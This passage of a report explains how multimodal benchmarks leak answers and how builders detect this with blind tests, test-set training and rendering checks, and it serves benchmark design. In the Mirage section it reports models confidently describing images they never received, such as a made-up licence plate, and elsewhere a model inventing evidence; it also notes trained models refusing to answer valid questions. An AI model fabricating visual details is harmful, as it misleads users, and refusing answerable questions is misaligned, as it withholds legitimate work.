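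It may sometimes be harmless for a model to find the right answer from the options alone. In an example from *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it's the only drink, which is a shortcut, or it might work out that the question is about recycling and answer that. *BenchMarker* therefore has models guess the question too, and reports a shortcut only if they find the right answer but guess the wrong question. Guessing the question is rarely enough for composed scenes, because a model that correctly guesses "Which object is in both pictures?" still can't answer it without the pictures.

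A high options-only score also doesn't prove that models use the leak when they have the whole item. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested twelve language models on 820 text questions designed to catch models that relied on the options, and found no sign of this reliance when the models also had the question. But RAVEN and the older caption tests show that models can learn to use a leak when they are trained on a benchmark's own kind of item, so a leak is worth fixing even if current models don't use it.

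### A procedure for making and checking the options

In a simple version of the mug and duck task, two pictures share exactly one object, and the model picks that object from four options.

1. Decide which mistake each wrong option should reveal. One could be an object that is only in the first picture, another an object that is only in the second, and the third something in neither picture that resembles the shared object.
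2. Draw right and wrong options from the same set of objects, with names of the same style and length. If a language model suggests the options, have people check them. Balepur and colleagues found that options written by language models had made one text benchmark harder, but that some were implausible and others were also correct.
3. Use the scene record to confirm that every wrong option is wrong, and the stored list of overlapping names to reject pairs such as "spoon" and "kitchenware".
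4. Where possible, make four items from each list, with the same question and the options in the same order, so that each option is right once. A model that sees only the list can't tell these items apart, so it will average exactly 25% on them.
5. If that takes too many pictures, make each object the right answer in a quarter of the lists it appears in, and put the right answer in each position equally often.
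6. Run the options-only check with at least two different language models, and with a small classifier trained on half of the lists and tested on the other half. The classifier matters because it can learn patterns that are specific to this benchmark, as the networks trained on RAVEN did. Keep all items that share a list in the same half.
7. Compare the result with guessing. On 1,000 separate lists, a model that guesses should score between about 22% and 28% (own calculation, 95% range).

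In an invented example, the language models score 26% and the trained classifier scores 41%. The builder finds that "mug" is correct in 45% of the lists that contain it, and "stapler" in 8%. The item generator had drawn the shared objects from the 40 objects with the best 3D models, but the wrong options from all 129. Deleting the lists that the classifier got right would keep that classifier from using this pattern, but another might still use it, as happened with SugarCrepe. The builder should instead correct the item generator, produce new lists and train a new classifier on them.

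## Testing whether questions can be answered without the image

A benchmark item might show a toy car on a shelf, with the question "How many wheels does the car have?" and the options 3, 4, 5 and 6. A model can choose 4 without the image because cars usually have four wheels. Researchers find such questions with a blind test, in which they give a model the questions and options but no images. In *HumanVQA* (2026), a test with 960 items, GPT-6-Luna scored 88% with the images and 54% without them.

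A blind score is hard to interpret without comparing it to guessing, and always giving the most common answer can score higher than guessing. In a 3D-reasoning test from October 2026, three models that received no images answered "3" to every question about the number of visible floors in a block structure, and 43% of these answers were right. As a control, the researchers also set a five-option task in which the correct volume was always the third option. Gemma4-31B picked the third option every time and scored 100% without images.

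A model can answer correctly without the image by using knowledge from training, as with the car. *NaturalBench* (2024) gives the example of a question from an older benchmark, "Is the African Elephant the smallest or largest land animal?" A model can also use patterns in the benchmark's questions and answers. In VQA, an early collection of questions about photographs, "yes" was right for 87% of the questions that began "Do you see a". *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) explains that people wrote these questions while looking at the photographs, so they asked about a clock tower only when they could see one.

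Benchmark builders can often avoid questions that are answerable from general knowledge by giving objects arbitrary properties, as CLEVR does with its coloured solids. Regularities in the questions and answers are harder to notice because they appear only across many questions.

### Training a model on the test

An ordinary blind test can miss regularities, since a model that has never seen a benchmark's answers has no way of knowing that one of them is unusually common. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, suggest that builders look for these patterns by training a model on the test itself before they release it. Their Test-set Stress-Test has these steps:

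1. Divide the questions at random into k equal groups, called folds. Brown and colleagues used five.
2. Train a text-only model on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the folds.
3. Give it the questions in the remaining fold. For a multiple-choice question, its score is the probability it assigns to the right option. For a question with a numerical answer, the score depends on how close the model's number is.
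4. Repeat this until each fold has been the remaining one once. Every question then has a score from a model that didn't train on it.
5. Average the scores, and subtract the average that the same model gets without this training.

The difference in step 5 separates what the model already knew from what it learned from the benchmark. In a made-up example, the untrained model gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and the trained model gives it 0.75. The question's score is then 0.75, of which 0.45 comes from training on the other questions.

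Brown and colleagues ran their tests with Qwen2-7B, a small language model, which took about 36 minutes on one graphics card for a benchmark of 5,130 questions. They tested VSI-Bench, which has questions about distances, sizes and numbers of objects in videos of rooms, and CV-Bench, which has similar questions about photographs. They also tested MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, and MMStar, which already excluded questions that language models could answer without the image.

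| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on the other folds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

In an ordinary blind test, the untrained model scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, so the two look equally sound. Training added only 5.4 points on MMStar but 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions, which revealed a large problem that the ordinary test missed.

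Training a model on MMMU's questions didn't help it answer them without the images, but GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly that way, probably from knowledge it already had. A benchmark builder therefore needs to test a strong model without the images, as well as a model trained on the questions.

The differences in the table are less exact than they look. When Brown and colleagues repeated the procedure, the CV-Bench figure varied from about 13 to 18 points, and counting correct answers instead of averaging probabilities changes the MMMU figure to +5.4. Differences of around five points are therefore weak evidence of a pattern. A small difference also doesn't show that a benchmark has no such pattern, since a stronger model might learn more.

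Some questions can be answered without the image because their answers are predictable. The answer to over half of VSI-Bench's counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are closer in 60 of 64 cases and bookcases in none of 42. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90 centimetres along their longest side, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 centimetres. A simple statistical model that relied almost entirely on the typical size of each kind of object scored 61% on the size questions, while a baseline that used only the frequency of each answer scored 30%.

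### Why item generators have the same problem

A program writes the questions in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench by filling in templates with data about each scene, and an item generator works the same way. An item generator also composes the scenes, which neither benchmark does, and its choices about what they contain can add further regularities.

Suppose a generator fills each scene with ten objects, picking each at random from five equally likely kinds, one of which is mugs. Each scene with at least one mug is paired with the question "How many mugs are there?" The answer is 2 in 34% of these scenes (own calculation), although nobody intended to favour that number. The generator could instead draw the number of mugs first, from equally likely values, and then place that many.

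Object sizes can be even more predictable in synthetic scenes than in real rooms. If the builder has only one 3D model of a mug and never rescales it, every mug is equally tall, and a vision model that has seen one answer can give the same answer for every other mug. Answers to depth questions can also be predictable. If the program puts small objects in front so that large ones don't hide them, the book will be closer than the bookcase nearly every time.

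Models can learn such patterns without ever seeing the test. Brown and colleagues made 10,000 new questions with VSI-Bench's templates, using rooms that aren't in the benchmark, and trained the vision-language model LLaVA-Video-7B on them. They then tested it on VSI-Bench with and without the videos:

| | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With video | 36.7 | 57.1 | +20.4 |
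| Without video | 25.9 | 44.7 | +18.8 |
| Difference | 10.8 | 12.4 | +1.6 |

The second row suggests that most of the gain in the top row came from learning which answers are common, rather than from getting better at judging space. The video added 10.8 points before training and 12.4 afterwards, so only 1.6 points of the gain clearly depend on it. The model may have learned more about space than that, because it could have learned to see the answer to a question that it could also answer from the text. We can't tell from these scores whether it did.

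### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

Builders can use each question's score to decide which questions to rewrite or delete. Deleting questions changes which answers are common among the rest, so the automatic procedure by Brown and colleagues deletes the highest-scoring questions in batches and repeats the test after each one.

For the set they released, VSI-Bench-Debiased, they instead wrote filters by hand for each type of question. These filters use answer statistics, such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind. They removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%. The trained LLaVA-Video-7B's blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points.

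Deleting half of a benchmark could change this gap by chance. As a control, Brown and colleagues deleted a random 54% of the questions in each of ten trials, and the gap stayed at 12.4 on average. The gap's growth therefore depends on which questions the filters removed. The automatic procedure, which deleted the same share of each question type, produced gaps of 14.1 to 14.7.

The filters made much less difference to models that hadn't learned the patterns. Of the seven models, the two with the highest blind scores saw their gaps grow by 4.3 and 6.8 points, while the gaps for the other five changed by between −0.5 and +2.2. On MMMU, where there was little to learn, deleting the 100 highest-ranked questions changed one model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5, well within the range that random deletion produced.

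The smaller set also measures something different. The filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. A score near 50% on the 54 remaining medium questions has a margin of error of about ±13 points (own calculation). Removing objects of typical size also makes unusual sizes more common than in real rooms, and a model could learn that pattern too. Brown and colleagues warn that deletion can create new patterns, and they didn't repeat their test on the smaller set.

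It is also unclear which questions to delete. The language model and the simple statistical model each picked 200 questions for removal, but only about 19 were the same (own calculation from the published overlap). Someone with an item generator can correct the generator instead of deleting questions, as with leaky answer lists.

### Models that describe images they never received

The result of a blind test also depends on what the model is told about the missing image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions that each refer to an image, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and sent them to models with no image attached. Every model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini-3-Pro, for example, reported the Texas plate "BYR 3342" and counted 98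 people in a nonexistent crowd. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models described such details 90% to 100% of the time.

Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a mirage. They then removed the images from six benchmarks, three of them medical, and calculated a mirage score for four models:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%

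Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and the averages for single benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%. These figures overstate the problem because the formula doesn't subtract what guessing would score. On VQA-RAD, which has only yes-or-no questions, a model that scored 75% with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 67% (own calculation).

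The scores also vary a lot between models. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, Asadi and colleagues report that Gemini-3-Pro answered 335 of 1,042 questions correctly without images, an accuracy 47% as high as with images (own calculation). That doesn't fit their statement that every model got more of its accuracy from the text than from the images.

Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks with the images left out. It scored lower on all three when the instructions said that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. They think that a model answering as if it had an image uses hidden patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. But the added instruction also asked for a reason, so the two conditions differed in more than one way. Whatever the cause, a builder who only asks models to guess may underestimate how many questions they can answer without the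 image. It is safer to run both versions and report the higher score.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only model with three billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On the benchmark's held-out questions, it outperformed all the leading vision-language models they tested, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. As with VSI-Bench, training on examples from the same source was enough for a model to learn the patterns.

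Builders can also replace the image with a blank one or with the image from a different question. *HumanVQA* used a plain grey image for models that can't run without one. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested ten models with blank and wrong images, and they answered as if the image were the right one in 45% to 88% of cases. Extra training lowered this to between 3% and 18%. The remaining errors were on wrong images of the same kind as the correct one, and the trained models also sometimes refused to answer when the image was correct.

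### A clean-up that also removes lucky guesses

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. Each model first answers the whole benchmark without images. The researchers then delete every question that at least one model got right and compare the models on the rest, this time with images. With three models, this left 428 of 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro (a harder version of MMMU), 514 of 2,000 in the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM, and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA.

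Much of this loss would occur even if no question leaked its answer. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one of them is right 49% of the time, so B-Clean would delete about half of the questions (own calculation).

The scores on the remaining questions are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.1 dropped from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing. B-Clean keeps only questions that the model answered incorrectly without the image, so repeating the same answer with the image is always marked wrong. A score below chance therefore doesn't show that the model gets nothing from the image.

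The order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 went from eight points ahead of Gemini-2.5-Pro to 1.1 points behind. The 1.1-point gap is about five questions (own calculation), so it is better described as a tie. Asadi and colleagues say that the scores are only for comparing the models that took part in the clean-up, since a new model would still have all its lucky guesses counted.

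Asking each question several times is a less drastic way to deal with lucky guesses. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested what models infer from images and videos, using 522 tasks that the models answer in their own words. The best model, GPT-6-Astra, made three attempts at each task. It solved 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. Without them, it passed 67 tasks at least once but only four on all three attempts.

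Many of the passes were on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a rower went in front of or behind another boat. Random guessing would get three such questions right one time in eight, so even the four may be luck. Some questions did help the model. One mentioned rescue workers clearing a muddy channel and asked what had caused it. The model correctly suggested a flood, then invented uprooted trees as evidence.

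The 6.6% is probably somewhat low, because in the blind test the model was told not to guess if it lacked information. But lucky guesses are rarer with open-ended answers, and Guo and colleagues found so few repeated successes that language alone can't explain much of the 53.6%.

### Asking one question about two pictures

A builder can also ask the same question about two pictures that call for different answers, so that a model that doesn't see the pictures can't reliably get both right. VisMin does something similar with pairs of pictures and captions.

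Researchers first did this with clip-art scenes. For *Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015), people received scenes with yes-or-no questions and changed each scene as little as possible to reverse the answer. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", they could move the sun into open sky. People couldn't reverse the answer for about 6% of the test scenes, for example because the clip-art library had no rain. For 15% of the balanced test set, most people gave a different answer from the one the editor had intended, so new scenes need checking as much as the originals.

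Goyal and colleagues extended the method to photographs in the second version of VQA. They showed workers a question, its answer and 24 photographs similar to the original, and asked them to pick one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. Workers couldn't find one for 22% of the questions. If the question was about the color of a banana, for instance, the photographs might not include a banana that wasn't yellow. An item generator doesn't have this problem, because it can copy a scene record, make the banana blue, and render the picture again.

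A benchmark needs to balance "yes" and "no" answers within each question, not just overall. In the first version of VQA, the answer was "yes" for 98% of questions that began "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those that began "Is the man standing". These biases partly cancel out in the total, but a model can still use both to guess answers from the questions alone. Asking each question about a pair of images, one where the answer is "yes" and one where it is "no", removes them.

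Goyal and colleagues paired pictures so that the same question has a different answer for each. With these pairs, a model that saw only the questions scored 43%, down from 48%. The drop is small because they scored each answer separately, so the model could still get one of the two right. For example, if the question is "How many mugs are on the table?" and the pictures show two mugs and three, a model that always answers "2" scores 50%. It would score zero if it had to get both pictures right to earn a point.

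*NaturalBench* uses this stricter scoring with two photographs and two questions. If the answer to the first question is "yes" for the first photograph and "no" for the second, the answers to the other question are reversed. One score requires all four answers to be right, which guessing achieves 6% of the time. A text-only GPT-3.5 trained on half of the questions did no better than chance on the other half, but the same kind of training raised it well above chance on six older benchmarks.

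OpenAI's o3 answered 86% of the questions in *NaturalBench* correctly but got all four answers in a set right only 55% of the time, compared with 98% and 92% for people. This is partly because models tend to repeat an answer whatever the photograph shows. GPT-4o answered a question correctly for both photographs 65% of the time. This rose to 94% when the researchers adjusted the threshold between its two possible answers so that it had to give a different one for each photograph. The adjustment also raises the score expected from guessing from 25% to 50%, but GPT-4o could evidently detect more of the differences between photographs than its ordinary answers showed.

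### What a blind test can't detect

A low blind score doesn't prove that a benchmark has no shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this using a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They added a code word to each sentence, chosen so that neither word alone predicted the answer but the two together always did. A model that saw both sentences could score 100% without understanding either, and testing it on one sentence alone wouldn't reveal the shortcut.

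The same thing can happen by accident in composed scenes. In this invented benchmark, the item generator puts objects only in rooms where they belong:

| Room in the picture | "Is there a mug?" | "Is there a stapler?" |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | yes | no |
| Office | no | yes |

The answer to each question is "yes" half of the time, so a blind model scores 50%. The picture without the question also gives no information about the answer. But a model given both can score 100% by recognising the room, without finding a mug or a stapler. A blind test can't detect this shortcut, or any other that relies on a clue inside the picture. Pairing two pictures of the same kitchen, with and without the mug, would remove the shortcut, but pairing a kitchen with an office would not.

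A blind test does not show how a model reached its answer when it had the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that an answer alone doesn't show whether the model ignored the image, so researchers compare its answers with and without it. Matching answers suggest that the model ignored the image, but don't prove it. When asked the colour of a pavement, a model may answer "grey" without the image because most pavements are grey, and give the same answer with the image because it used the visual information.

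The result also depends on which models take the test. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) warns that results from a small or one-sided group of models may reflect those models more than the questions. If none of the models can read charts, for example, they will fail a chart question with or without the image, so comparing their scores can't show whether the question needs the image.

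A builder may prefer to keep the questions that some models answer correctly without the image and report results on the others separately. *HumanVQA* repeated its main analysis for each model on the 317 to 498 items that the model had missed without the image. It also helps to read the questions that models answer correctly without the image. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark of expert knowledge, reviewed the 60 questions that GPT-5-Mini had answered this way and found that the text of some contained enough clues to answer them.

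## Scoring well through rendering clues, practice or tools

Even when a model needs the picture to answer a question, it may not need the ability being tested. For example, a hypothetical benchmark asks "Is there a mug on the table?" about photographs of empty tables, half of which have had a mug pasted in by a program. The pasted mug has a thin bright outline and no shadow. A model can get every question right by looking for the outline, but it would also answer "yes" if the program pasted in a sponge.

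A blind test can't show whether a model relied on rendering clues, practised on thousands of similar scenes, or wrote a program to do the counting.

### Clues from the way the pictures were made

In *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017), Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert trained object detectors on household objects pasted onto photographs of rooms, and the detectors paid attention to the edges of the pasted patches. The researchers therefore made several copies of each scene with the objects in the same places but the edges blended differently, so that the look of an edge no longer helped to find an object.

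A benchmark builder can do something similar by pasting an object into every picture. If the "yes" pictures get a mug, the "no" pictures get a bowl with the same kind of edge and the same missing shadow. The bowl should also appear in the same range of positions, or a model could learn to check one spot on the table. Texture can also be a clue. If the mug is the only glossy object in the collection, a model can answer "yes" whenever it detects a highlight.

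*Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (Esfahani, Salem and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model relies on such clues. It uses 500 families of rendered scenes, each with one physically correct picture and ten that each break a rule, for example with a missing shadow, a floating object or a mirror that reflects the wrong thing. Each faulty picture has a matching correct version with the same objects, light and camera, so the two differ as little as possible apart from the fault.

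They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 300 of the families and tested it on three sets of 50 new ones. The scores are F1 scores averaged over the possible answers:

| Test set | What is new | Is there a fault? | Which fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The scenes | 94.8 | 64.0 |
| Appearance shift | Shapes, materials and lighting | 86.7 | 52.4 |
| Intervention shift | The way of making each fault | 77.9 | 40.8 |

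The last and most important set changed how the program made each fault. For example, a program can make a shadow fall in the wrong direction by changing the lighting or by transferring a shadow from another render. The model was trained on only one of these methods and tested on the other, in scenes that otherwise looked like the training scenes. Its score for naming the fault fell by 23 points, twice the drop for new shapes and materials, so it had partly learned to recognise how the program made each fault.

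Some of the drop may have occurred because the new faults are harder to see, even for people. People scored 82.0 on the standard set, but Esfahani and colleagues give no human score for the other two, so we can't check this. They also report these shifts only for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an old model, although they trained two newer ones.

Scores for single faults can show where to look for a rendering clue. In a pilot on familiar kinds of scene, the trained model's F1 score was 0.99 for missing contact shadows, the dark lines where objects touch the floor, but only 0.54 for missing reflections. Contact shadows are small, and Esfahani and colleagues warn that removing one can leave a bright halo, which the model may have detected instead. Removing the contact shadow from the correct pictures and then restoring it could test this, because both versions would then carry the same traces of editing.

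### Checking the background and small patches

Builders can check for clues like these before release by training a small image classifier on pictures with the evidence removed. For the mug question, they cover the mug with a grey rectangle and add rectangles of the same size, in the same range of positions, to the pictures without a mug. If the classifier can still predict the answer, the background contains a clue.

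A second classifier uses only small patches, say 32 pixels wide, which are too small to show a whole mug. It can detect pasted edges, smoothed areas and differences in image noise. Patches from the mug itself may contain legitimate evidence, such as part of a handle, so it helps to compare them with patches from the mug's edge and from elsewhere in the picture.

In an invented example, half of the answers are "yes" and the builder tests both classifiers on 2,000 pictures not used to train them. Guessing would score between about 48% and 52% (own calculation, 95% range). The background classifier scores 51% and the patch classifier 83%. The patch classifier's most confident predictions all come from patches along the rim of the mug, so the builder changes the pasting step and tests again.

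Pictures of the same scene must all go in the same half, training or test, or the classifier may just recognise the scene. As with text-only tests, a score near chance doesn't prove that the pictures are free of rendering clues.

### Practice on the same item generator

CLEVR is the best-known case of models learning to do well on one generator's test items. When Johnson and colleagues published it in December 2016, their best network answered 68.5% of the questions correctly, while people answered 92.6% correctly. A relation network from DeepMind, designed to compare pairs of objects, reached 95.5% in June 2017. By October 2018, a system that first turned each picture into a list of objects had reached 99.8%.

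These networks had trained on scenes and questions from the same generator as the test, which comes with about 700,000 training questions. They could answer new questions about new scenes, but two variations on CLEVR showed that what they had learned was narrow.

The first variation, CoGenT, is the test with swapped colours described earlier. In *FiLM*, Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017) trained a network that scored about 98% when cubes and cylinders had their familiar colours and 76% when the colours were swapped. Further training on the swapped colours raised its score on those to 97% but lowered its score on the original ones to 81%, so it still hadn't learned to treat shape and colour separately.

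*CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) changed the questions instead. CLEVR uses phrases such as "the same size as the brown cube" only in certain types of question. CLOSURE puts them into types where they never appeared in training. Networks that scored 97% to 99% on CLEVR often did much worse on CLOSURE, even though they had seen all the words and kinds of object before.

Practice has since become very cheap. In the R1-V project (2025), researchers trained a small version of the vision-language model Qwen2-VL to count objects in CLEVR-style pictures, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. After 100 training steps, which cost less than three dollars, it counted better than a version 36 times its size on Super-CLEVR, which shows vehicles instead of plain solids. The vehicles make this a fairer test than more cubes and spheres would, but the pictures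 are still renders in the same style and the question is still "how many", so the gain may not extend much to other kinds of pictures or questions.

### BabyVision: new ability or practice on puzzles?

The increase in BabyVision scores during 2026 raises the same question, although the benchmark is not synthetic. For *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 388 questions about pictures from the web, like those in children's puzzle books. A model might have to find the one tiger that differs from 48 others, follow a line through a tangle or count stacked blocks. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, while adults scored 94.1%.

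In July, Kimi (2026), the model team of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reported scores from 81.2% to 90.5% for five models, with Claude Fable 5 the highest. But those models could write and run Python programs, which Chen and colleagues don't appear to have allowed. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, gives some scores both with and without this help:

| Model | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
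| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | not reported |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% |

More than half of Qwen3.8-27B's apparent rise over January's best score comes from code (own calculation). But the two 27B models, which Qwen released in April and August, still differ by 37 points without code.

This gain looks more like the result of practice on puzzles than a general improvement in vision, because scores on other visual tests rose much less between the same two models. RealWorldQA, a test of everyday perception, rose from 84.1% to 85.9%, and ERQA, which tests reasoning for robots, rose from 62.5% to 65.5%. RealWorldQA may have had little room for improvement, but ERQA had plenty. The puzzles and these tests may also just draw on different skills. Qwen doesn't state in the model card whether it trained on similar puzzles.

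To test such practice, Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 more puzzles in the same way as the originals, removed duplicates and used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on them. Its BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, or about 19 more correct answers (own calculation). It gained 22 points on completing flat patterns, but got slightly worse at following lines and paths.

Several of the larger gains were on tasks where the model chooses one of a few pictures and had initially scored below chance. Its score on logic patterns rose from 12% to 26%, but guessing among three or four options would score 25% to 33%. The model may have learned little more than to choose an answer. A small amount of practice wasn't enough for a small model to score well, but the experiment doesn't rule out practice as the cause of the later scores, because a company can generate far more than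 1,400 puzzles.

Scores can also rise without the model learning anything about the tasks. *ResVision* (2026) changes how pictures are resized and inspected before a model answers. This raised average accuracy across four models from 42% to 78% on distinguishing fine details, and from 40% to 51% on following lines and paths. Over all 388 questions, it rose from 44% to 72% (own calculation). Many of the failures on small details therefore came from how the picture reached the model, while following a line seems to be harder for a different reason.

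To separate ability from practice, a builder can test the same skill in a form that nobody has used for training. A model that has learned to follow a line through crossings should cope with a maze, a metro map and a picture of tangled headphone cables. If it improves only on mazes, it has probably learned patterns specific to mazes and not the general skill. The builder could also keep a few types of task out of the public set and check whether scores on them rise with the rest.

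### Remembered answers

A model can also memorize the answer to a particular item. The documentation for EvalScope's *baby vision*, a tool for running the benchmark, shows one item in full. It is a seven-by-seven grid of tigers, and the odd one out, in the fourth row and seventh column, has no ears. The page also gives the answer, (4,7), and a worked solution, and both may have been in the training data of a model trained on web text.

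This item would be quite good at revealing a memorised answer. A model guessing without the picture has a one in 49 chance of being right, so a correct answer in a blind test would be hard to explain by luck, whereas a correct blind answer to a yes-or-no question is almost no evidence of memorisation. The builder can also redraw the picture, as Park and colleagues did with other benchmarks, so that a different tiger has no ears.

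Keeping the items private prevents most memorisation. Microsoft's *A Dynamic Benchmark for Image Understanding* describes a set of pictures for testing object recognition and spatial reasoning. Microsoft argues that memorisation can't explain the results, because a program makes the pictures and they aren't public. That is a good argument that models haven't memorised individual pictures, but a model could still have practised on pictures from a similar program, as the networks that solved CLEVR had.

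### Code that does the looking

A model that can run code can count the red circles in a flat drawing on a white background exactly, without recognising a circle. It writes a program that selects the red pixels, groups the ones that touch and counts the groups. The program miscounts if two circles overlap, and in a rendered scene, highlights and shadows make it harder to select the right pixels.

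A program can solve the tiger puzzle just as easily, without any concept of an ear. It cuts the picture into 49 tiles, compares each with the average tile and reports the one that differs most.

Kimi reports four other benchmarks with and without Python, for the same five models. These are their average scores (own calculation):

| Benchmark | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (college-level questions) | 81.2% | 84.1% |
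| MathVision (mathematics with figures) | 92.8% | 97.6% |
| CharXiv (scientific charts) | 84.6% | 90.6% |
| ZeroBench (very hard visual questions) | 20.4% | 39.4% |

The ZeroBench figures count a question as solved if any of five attempts was right, so they aren't comparable with the others, but the ZeroBench score still nearly doubles with tools. On MathVision, code almost removes the differences between models' scores. Claude Opus 4.8 was 9.1 points behind GPT 5.6 Sol without Python and 0.7 points behind with it.

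How much a tool helps depends on how well the model uses it. Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-27B scored almost the same on BabyVision without code, but code added 6 points to the first model's score and 20 to the second's, so a score with code partly measures how well a model programs.

Image tools can help much less when the scenes are realistic. *AgentVista* (2026) tested models on difficult tasks with realistic scenes. Gemini 3 Pro solved 18.2% with no tools, 20.1% with image-processing tools, and 27.3% when it could also search the web. The percentages fit a set of 209 tasks, so the image tools added only about four correct answers (own calculation). Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained about eight. Counting is an exception. *ToolVision* (2026) trained a model to use visual tools, and the model's average error on FSC-147, a set of photographs with many objects to count, fell from 44.7 objects to 11.6.

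Whether tools are legitimate depends on what the builder wants to claim. A pharmacy that counts pills in a photograph needs the right number and has no reason to forbid code. A researcher who claims that a model can see small differences between shapes needs its score without code. Anyone who compares models with the adults who took BabyVision also needs the score without code, unless the adults could write programs too.

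Cropping and enlarging are harder to classify because they restore details lost when the picture was scaled down, but the model still has to recognise what it sees. A builder could therefore report three scores: without tools, with cropping and enlarging only, and with code. The builder could also save the programs that models write and read a sample to find out how many of the programs did the measuring themselves.

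At the least, scores with and without tools should be charted separately. Qwen lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 12.6% on BabyVision without code, and Kimi lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 81.2% with it. On one chart, these would look like a 69-point gain between two closely related models, but readers couldn't tell how much the model itself had improved.

### New scenes as a defence

The smallest change a builder can make to an item generator's scenes is to use a new seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. A new seed makes remembered answers useless, but it doesn't prevent practice on similar items if the generator is public. Anyone with the generator and the seed can reproduce the test exactly, so the builder should keep the seed private until the results are out. The new items themselves are no longer fully private once a company's servers have received them.

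Using new 3D objects and a different renderer also removes clues that came from the old ones. This change may introduce new clues, and it can accidentally make the test easier or harder, so people should take both versions of the test.

*DynaMath* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tests models on many variants of the same question. It has 501 mathematics questions with figures, each written as a program that can change the numbers or the figure. With ten variants of each question, GPT-4o got about 64% of all variants right, but its worst-case accuracy, the share of questions for which it got all ten variants right, was only about 35%.

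Careless mistakes can lower a worst-case score, as can memorisation. A model that understands a question but makes a careless mistake 2% of the time would get all ten variants right only 82% of the time. If GPT-4o had been equally likely to solve every variant and its errors had been independent, its worst-case accuracy would have been about 1% (own calculation). Its actual accuracy was far higher, so it could solve some questions reliably and others hardly at all. A better test for memorisation is to compare accuracy on the published version of each question with average accuracy on its new variants.

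That comparison needs a control, since the new items may happen to be harder. A good control is a model that finished training before the benchmark came out. In this invented example, Model A is such a model and Model B is newer. Each set has 1,000 items:

| | Model A | Model B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published items | 60% | 82% | 22 points |
| New seed, same generator | 57% | 68% | 11 points |
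| New objects, renderer and question wording | 52% | 55% | 3 points |

Model A can't have memorised the old items, but it scores 3 points lower on items generated with a new seed, so the new items are probably a little harder. Model B scores 14 points lower. The extra 11-point drop, with a margin of error of about ±6, suggests that Model B memorised some of the published answers.

Model B's lead shrinks by another 8 points (±6) when the objects, renderer and wording change, which suggests practice on this generator or similar ones. The remaining 3 points could be chance, since the margin of error is about ±4 (own calculations, 95% confidence intervals that treat all answers as independent). Someone who had seen only the results on the published items would have thought Model B was far better at the task.

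A single older model used as the control might perform unusually well or badly with the new renderer, so three or four would be safer. If the cause matters, the builder should also change the objects, the renderer and the wording one at a time, because the last row can't show which of them Model B had come to depend on.

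## Setting the difficulty and scoring the answers

Even when a benchmark has no shortcuts, its scores depend on how hard the items are and how the builder scores partly right answers. In Common-O, Ross and colleagues scored single yes-or-no answers in the one-picture control. The main test used two pictures and exact-match scoring, so a model got a point only for picking exactly the shared objects from a list of seven plus "No objects are in common". GPT-4o scored 77% on the control and 35% on the main test, while Meta's PerceptionLM 8B scored 85% and 2%.

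### What exact-match scoring does to Common-O

To see how far the scoring rule alone could lower a score, suppose that a model makes seven judgements, one per object, that each is as accurate as its answers in the control, and that its errors are independent. It then gets the whole list right with probability p⁷, where p is its accuracy in the control. The last column gives this figure (own calculation):

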